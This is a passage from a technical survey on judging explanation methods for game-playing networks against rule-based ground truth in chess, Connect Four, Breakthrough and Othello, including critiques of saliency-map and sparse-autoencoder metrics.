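Another problem is that the twelve grids don't include whose turn it is, and the pieces usually don't reveal it unless a king is in check. The same arrangement gives the network identical inputs whether White or Black is to move, so a method that uses only the network and its input produces the same map in both cases. That map can't match both masks, because one marks the squares that Black controls and the other marks those that White controls.

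Guided Grad-CAM's good distances on this class are suspicious for another reason. The version for the first layer has an average Chebyshev distance of 1.00 and no correlation value. Blank maps would produce both results, because a blank map is wrong by exactly 1 on every marked square and its correlation is undefined when its scores don't vary. Grad-CAM can return a map of all zeros because it discards negative values, as Captum's description explains. The first-layer version still has the second-lowest Euclidean distance on "no check", 5.48, after the version for the last layer. Some of Guided Grad-CAM's overall lead may therefore come from maps that contain no explanation.

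### Checks on newer chess explanations

Researchers have since developed more ways to explain chess programs but have mostly judged them by other standards. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, object to removing pieces because one missing piece can change a position completely. They instead trained a second network to hide as much of the board as possible from the chess network while the chess network learns to predict good moves. A piece that stays hidden can't have directly influenced the prediction.

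They judged the resulting maps by inspecting them on puzzles and positions from famous games. In one mate-in-one puzzle, the king about to be mated got a low score. They suspect the network could infer where the king was, because the king's score rose when they moved it to a less usual square. Connect Four networks can infer hidden colours in much the same way. A mask of essential pieces would at least have flagged such cases automatically.

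*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) returns to removing pieces, but averages over many combinations. Spinnato converted the evaluation of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, into White's chance of winning and computed approximate Shapley values for all pieces except the kings, which an engine requires. If a reduced position is illegal, his program switches the player to move, and if the position is still illegal, it assigns a chance of 50%.

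One of Spinnato's examples has two white rooks against a black queen in an even position. Each rook gets a Shapley value of +0.28 and the queen gets −0.56. Taking one rook off the board lowers White's chance by only 0.22. The two numbers for the rook differ because the Shapley value also counts what the rook is worth when other pieces are missing. Spinnato warns readers about this difference.

He cites Mücke and Pfahler but doesn't use their masks. His evidence is a selection of positions with a known theme, such as a trapped rook or a pinned queen, in which the scores fit what a chess player would say. This makes the method plausible, but a handful of chosen examples can't show how often it goes wrong. Some of his claims would be easy to check. For example, he says that a knight contributes little to a mate in two, and a program could remove the knight and test whether the mate still works.

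Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, replaced scores for pieces with statements about the board. Their method, BinProp, uses a language model to write short programs that test for a motif, such as "the player to move is ahead in material". BinProp keeps motifs that are more common in winning than in losing positions. To explain why one move is better than another, it picks the motifs that best separate the positions that follow the first move from those that follow the second.

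The researchers tested this on 100 starting positions. For each one, a motif had to be true of eight unseen positions in which the better move had kept its advantage. It also had to be false of eight positions that followed the weaker move, and of eight in which the player chose the better move but later lost the advantage. The score is the lowest of the accuracies on these three groups. With the language model Fable 5, BinProp averaged 29.6%, compared with 3.1% when the researchers simply asked the model for motifs.

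A program that answered true or false by coin flip would average about 35% on this score, because it would rarely get every board in a group wrong. But a real chess concept often holds on all of the boards or on none, which gives it a score of 0. The scores can rank methods that propose real concepts, but they don't show that a typical motif explains its move.

Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled players to compare explanations. The players preferred BinProp's explanations in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could still be due to chance. It was stronger on questions where the players agreed.

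Neither Spinnato nor Press and Golubev used rule-based ground truth. The labels for BinProp come from Stockfish's evaluations, which show which side is better but not why. Press and Golubev say they don't measure whether a motif matches the engine's own reasoning. They also leave out forced mates, because the mating line already explains the move. This makes sense for their purpose, but it excludes the positions where the rules come closest to giving a reason for a move.

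An older way to judge saliency maps is by whether they help people. In *Explain Your Move*, people solved 56.67% of chess puzzles without a map and 72.41% with maps from SARFA, the paper's own method. With maps from two earlier methods, they solved only 40.84% and 24.60%, fewer than with no map. We can't tell from these results whether SARFA's maps accurately described the engine.

Some of the latest work also uses rules, but to check other things. Press and Golubev describe ACT-Eval, which splits written chess commentary into single claims and checks the factual ones with chess software. This can catch a false claim that a piece is pinned, but a true claim may still have nothing to do with why the move is good. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) looks inside a chess network for features, internal signals that become active on certain squares. It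 uses rule-based tests to measure how reliably a feature goes with a pattern such as a possible capture. These tests can confirm what a feature represents, but not that the network chose its move because of it.

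## Ground truth from later play in Breakthrough and from board state in Othello

The chess and Connect Four tests take their ground truth from the board position where the network makes its decision. A finished game also records the later moves, so a tester can check whether a method highlights the piece that goes on to win. Pálsson's doctoral dissertation, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), describes a test of this kind that he and Yngvi Björnsson first published in *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents*.

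In Breakthrough, each player starts with two full rows of pawn-like pieces. A piece moves one square forward, straight or diagonally, and captures only diagonally. The first player to get a piece to the far row wins, and draws are impossible. Pálsson and Björnsson used a board with five columns and six rows, which gives each player ten pieces.

They trained an AlphaZero-style network on 630,000 games of self-play. It outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player to move. They applied the explanation methods to the value, so the maps explain the predicted result, whereas the Connect Four maps explain the choice of column.

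### The piece that will win

For each game, the researchers went back four plies from the winning move (a ply is one move by one player) and looked at the score each method gave to the piece that would reach the far row. LIME and Shapley value sampling gave it the highest scores. The gradient methods did poorly, and single-piece removal did worst. The researchers plot these results without giving exact numbers.

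This target is weaker than a winning line. Three red pieces in a row make a move a win whatever anyone does later, but which piece wins at Breakthrough depends on the choices of both players. The opponent may have blundered after the examined position, in which case the piece wasn't yet important. Another piece might also have won, as on this board, where W is White, B is Black, and White moves up the board and is to play:

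```
6   .  .  .  .  .
5   .  .  .  .  .
4   .  .  B  .  .
3   W  .  .  .  W
2   .  .  .  .  .
1   .  .  W  .  .
    a  b  c  d  e
```

White can win in three moves with either the piece on a3 or the one on e3, because Black can't catch either and is one move too slow in the race. If White happens to run with the a3 piece, the test counts only that piece as the correct answer and treats the e3 piece like any other.

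The target can also be too narrow when pieces work together. In one of the researchers' examples, White's pieces on d4 and c3 can win together, according to their expert-level assessment. Only one of them will reach the far row, so highlighting the other earns no credit.

A search could remove much of this uncertainty. With at most ten pieces and three moves per piece, a player has at most 30 moves, so there are at most 30⁵ (about 24 million) ways to play the five plies ending with the winning move. A program could keep only the positions in which White can force a win and only one piece can complete it. It could also play many games from each position and credit each piece with the share of games in which it makes the winning move.

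The test also needs a baseline that scores pieces only by how far they have advanced. A piece that wins three moves later can't be more than three rows from the far row, so this baseline would probably do well without looking at the network. Pálsson and Björnsson didn't include one, but they trained a second model to predict each method's scores from eight simple features of a piece and its position. The piece's row accounted for about 65% of the total importance for Shapley sampling and 36% for single-piece removal, which might explain part of the gap between their results. It can't explain the whole gap, because the share for Integrated Gradients was 66% and that method did less well than Shapley sampling.

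### Deleting a piece and playing on

A second test measures whether the highlighted piece is needed. The researchers took 10,000 positions from self-play, each 10 to 30 plies into a game. The network played each one out twice, once unchanged and once without the piece that a method ranked highest for the player to move. The researchers grouped the positions into nine bins by the value the network assigned them. The table shows how often the player to move won in the middle bin, where the average value was 0.00, and in the strongest bin, where it was 0.90. The last column gives the win rate in the middle bin when they deleted the lowest-ranked piece instead.

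| Method | Middle bin, top piece deleted | Strongest bin, top piece deleted | Middle bin, lowest piece deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Single-piece removal | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| GradientShap | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
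| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

Single-piece removal, which came last in the previous test, leads or ties for the lead in the six bins with the highest values. Some of its leads are too small to mean much. Pálsson doesn't report the bin sizes, but if the bins were equal in size, each win rate would have a standard error of up to 1.5 percentage points.

The method has a built-in advantage, as with the checkmate mask in chess, because the test deletes the piece whose removal most lowers the network's value. If the value predicted wins perfectly, no other method could do better.

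The board above shows why single-piece removal can pass the deletion test but fail the test against later play. Suppose the value is 1 if White wins and 0 if Black wins. White still wins after deleting any one of its three pieces, so single-piece removal scores each of them 0. The Shapley value, computed over White's pieces, gives 1/2 to each runner and 0 to the piece on c1, which can't stop Black by itself. If a runner later wins the game, Shapley sampling will have scored it highly, but single-piece removal will have scored it 0. Those zeros don't lower single-piece removal's score in the deletion test, because no single deletion changes the result.

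The researchers' third test does penalise it. They started from positions in which the player to move was a slight favourite, then deleted that player's pieces one by one, beginning with the lowest-ranked. A good ranking should keep the win rate high for as long as possible. LIME and Shapley sampling clearly did best, while single-piece removal and the gradient did notably worse than the rest. On the board above, single-piece removal gives all three white pieces a score of 0, so if the ranking is fixed at the start, both runners may be the first pieces deleted.

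In the last column of the table, deleting the piece that single-piece removal ranked lowest reduced the win rate to 0.46, while deleting Shapley sampling's choice raised it to 0.58. This is harder to explain, because single-piece removal should also be the best at finding the piece a player can most easily do without. Perhaps unimportant pieces differ so little that errors in the network's value estimates determine their order. Shapley sampling averages over many boards, which would reduce such errors.

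### How the rankings compare across games

No method leads in every game:

| Test | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, winning line | DeepShap, Gradient, LRP, Guided Backpropagation | Frank-Wolfe, behind Shapley sampling |
| Connect Four, tournament | Guided Backpropagation, Frank-Wolfe, DeepShap | SmoothGrad |
| Chess, correlation with the checkmate mask | Single-piece removal | Gradient |
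| Breakthrough, deleting the top piece | Single-piece removal | Gradient |
| Breakthrough, the piece that will win | LIME, Shapley sampling | Single-piece removal |
| Breakthrough, deleting the lowest pieces | LIME, Shapley sampling | Gradient, single-piece removal |

Single-piece removal comes first exactly where the test itself removes one piece at a time. The reversal between Connect Four and Breakthrough is more interesting. Shapley sampling trailed the gradient and the methods that modify backpropagation in Connect Four, but in Breakthrough it was among the best and the gradient among the worst. At least four differences could account for this:

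- **The output.** The Connect Four test explains the probability of one move. The Breakthrough tests explain a value that depends on the whole race, including the opponent's attack.
- **The way pieces disappear.** Wäldchen and colleagues hid colours and left the squares occupied, with a network trained for this. Pálsson and Björnsson deleted pieces from boards given to an ordinary network. That may be less of a problem than it sounds, since captures make boards with few pieces a normal part of Breakthrough.
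- **The target.** A winning line needs all three of its pieces at once, which suits gradients. A future win may be possible with several different pieces, and then the slope at the full board can be close to zero for each of them.
- **The network.** The two networks differ in design and training, and each study tested only one.

I suspect the target matters most, but the two studies change everything at once, so they can't settle the question.

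Both networks have a policy and a value output, so a tester could easily isolate the effect of the output by running the same methods on both outputs of the same network. To isolate the effect of the target, the tester could use Breakthrough positions in which exactly one piece is one step from the far row. The rules would then determine the correct mask, as they do for a winning line, although the mask would contain only one piece. If the gradient did well on these positions but poorly four plies earlier, the need to look ahead would probably explain the difference.

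### Grading features inside a network

Game rules can also be used to check explanations of a network's internal activity. Othello-GPT, whose latent saliency maps failed when a move trapped discs in two directions, receives only a list of moves. A program can replay those moves to determine what is on every square. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used such facts to grade sparse autoencoders.

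A sparse autoencoder is meant to break a network's activity into understandable parts. After each move, the sixth layer of Othello-GPT produces 512 numbers. The autoencoder learns to rebuild them as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary of several thousand, and the strength of each pattern is called a feature. Training uses no labels and rewards accurate rebuilding with few active features. Ideally each feature stands for one thing, such as a disc on a certain square, but for most networks nobody has a list of the features an autoencoder should find.

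For Othello, Karvonen and colleagues wrote such a list. It has 128 yes-or-no properties, one for each combination of 64 squares and two colours. They treat a feature as "on" when it exceeds a chosen fraction of its highest value, and compare it with a property by the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Coverage looks for the best single feature for each property:

coverage = (1/|G|) · Σ over all properties g in G of [ highest F1 of any one feature for g ]

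Board reconstruction uses many features together:

1. On 1,000 games, find every feature that has a precision of at least 0.95 for some property, meaning that the property holds at least 95% of the time when the feature is on.
2. On 1,000 other games, predict that a property holds whenever at least one of its features is on.
3. Compute the F1 score of the predicted board, ignoring empty squares, and average over all positions.

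Coverage and reconstruction scores can differ widely. Suppose ten features each detect a different tenth of the boards with a black disc on d3, and none activates on boards without one. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so its F1, and therefore the coverage for this property, is only 0.18. The reconstruction score is 1 because it combines all ten features.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders for an Othello model and as many for a similar model trained on chess games. The table gives the best scores for piece positions. Linear probes, which learn each property from labelled examples, show how much of the information is available.

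| | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained model | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The features together recover most of the board, though less than the probes do. Autoencoders with 8,192 features scored better than those with 4,096, although the two sizes were equal on older measures, which don't use the board.

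The untrained model is the control that the Connect Four experiments lacked, and it is especially useful for other chess properties. Whether the player to move still has a queen, for example, is easy to guess from how long the game has lasted. An autoencoder on the untrained model reached a reconstruction score of 0.95 for this property, against 0.97 on the trained one. For the same reason, Karvonen and colleagues didn't count chess pieces on their starting squares. The chess model's first layer holds very little information about the board, yet counting those pieces raised the score of an autoencoder on that layer from 0.01 to 0.52.

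### Reusing the scores to study illegal moves

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) reused both scores in *From States to Dynamics*, a study of how Othello-GPT represents rule violations. They replaced one move in a legal game with an illegal one that used an occupied square, trapped no discs, or would have been legal only for the other player. Then they measured how far the model's internal activity shifted from one move to the next. An unusually small shift counts as a sign of an illegal move, and their detector compares the shifts just before and just after the move being tested.

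The detector told illegal moves from legal ones with an AUROC of about 0.68 on the raw activity and about 0.75 on the features of a gated autoencoder, a variant that computes separately whether a feature is on and how strong it is. The second figure is probably slightly too high, because it is the best result from eight types of autoencoder compared on the same 500 games. A linear probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves reached 0.94, so the model holds far more information about legality than the detector extracts.

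The board scores indirectly affected which autoencoders were chosen. Cao and colleagues averaged coverage and reconstruction with two measures of how well an autoencoder preserves the model's activity to find the best version of each of the eight types. Those eight versions had about 219 active features on average, and the researchers then chose the version of each type closest to that number. The final eight therefore have similar sparsity but very different reconstruction scores, from 0.464 to 0.938. The study doesn't report whether autoencoders with better board scores were also better at detection, which would have helped test whether the scores predict anything beyond the board.

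Coverage for Othello can't exceed 128/192, or 0.667, because the evaluation code divides by 192 properties but doesn't score the 64 for empty squares. Cao and colleagues left this flaw uncorrected so that their numbers would be comparable with the original ones. If the original scores have the same ceiling, correcting for it would raise the trained model's score from 0.52 to 0.78 and the untrained model's from 0.27 to 0.40. The linear probe's 0.99 can't have been subject to this ceiling, so the gap between autoencoders and probes would be much smaller than in the table.

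The corrected 0.40 is also about what a useless feature would get. An average of 34 squares are occupied over a whole game, so each player's discs cover about 27% of the board. A feature that is always on has a precision of 0.27 and a recall of 1 for a typical property, which gives an F1 of 0.42.

### When the network stores the board in other terms

Both scores depend on the tester's list of properties. Earlier researchers found that linear probes could read Othello-GPT's board much better as "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player to move, than as black and white. Suppose a feature is on exactly when the disc on d3 belongs to the player to move, and a tester grades it against "black disc on d3". If the disc is black as often as white on each player's turn, the feature's precision and recall are both 0.5. Its F1 falls from 1 to 0.5 even though the network and the autoencoder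 are the same, and it doesn't count towards reconstruction because its precision is below 0.95.

Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the model's activity only right before White moves, when "mine" always means white. This works only because researchers already knew how the model stores colours. One of their chess features activates for a knight on e2 or e7, depending on whose turn it is. They think it may represent an opposing knight one step from the opponent's back row. A list with separate entries for e2 and e7 would split that idea into two partial matches.

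Other features may not correspond to squares. Cao and colleagues cite work that found neurons in Othello-GPT that respond when a move traps discs. A feature for "a line of opposing discs ends in one of mine" would directly help predict legal moves, but it could get a low score for every square. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their list may leave out important concepts. For chess they added properties such as pins and forks, but even the linear probes had F1 scores of only 0.67 and 0.68 on those two. The model may not represent them, or may represent them in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

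A model may not store the same board the same way each time. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier finding that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games may predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. A probe could read the correct board both times, even though the model's prediction evidently also depends on something else.

A high probe score doesn't show that the network uses a property, either. Pálsson tested this with the chess program Stockfish. He trained versions of its network without positions that contained a given concept, such as a queen advantage, and measured how much playing strength they lost. He compared this loss with how accurately a probe could read the concept from the ordinary network. The correlation was 0.69 for a linear probe and 0.73 for a more complex one. His plot shows only six concepts, so even the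 higher figure has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.97.

A tester can guard against a poor choice of terms by grading every feature against several lists of terms, such as black and white, mine and theirs, and lines of trapped discs. A much higher score with one list is evidence about how the network stores the board. Low scores on all of them are ambiguous, because the autoencoder may have failed or the right list may be missing.
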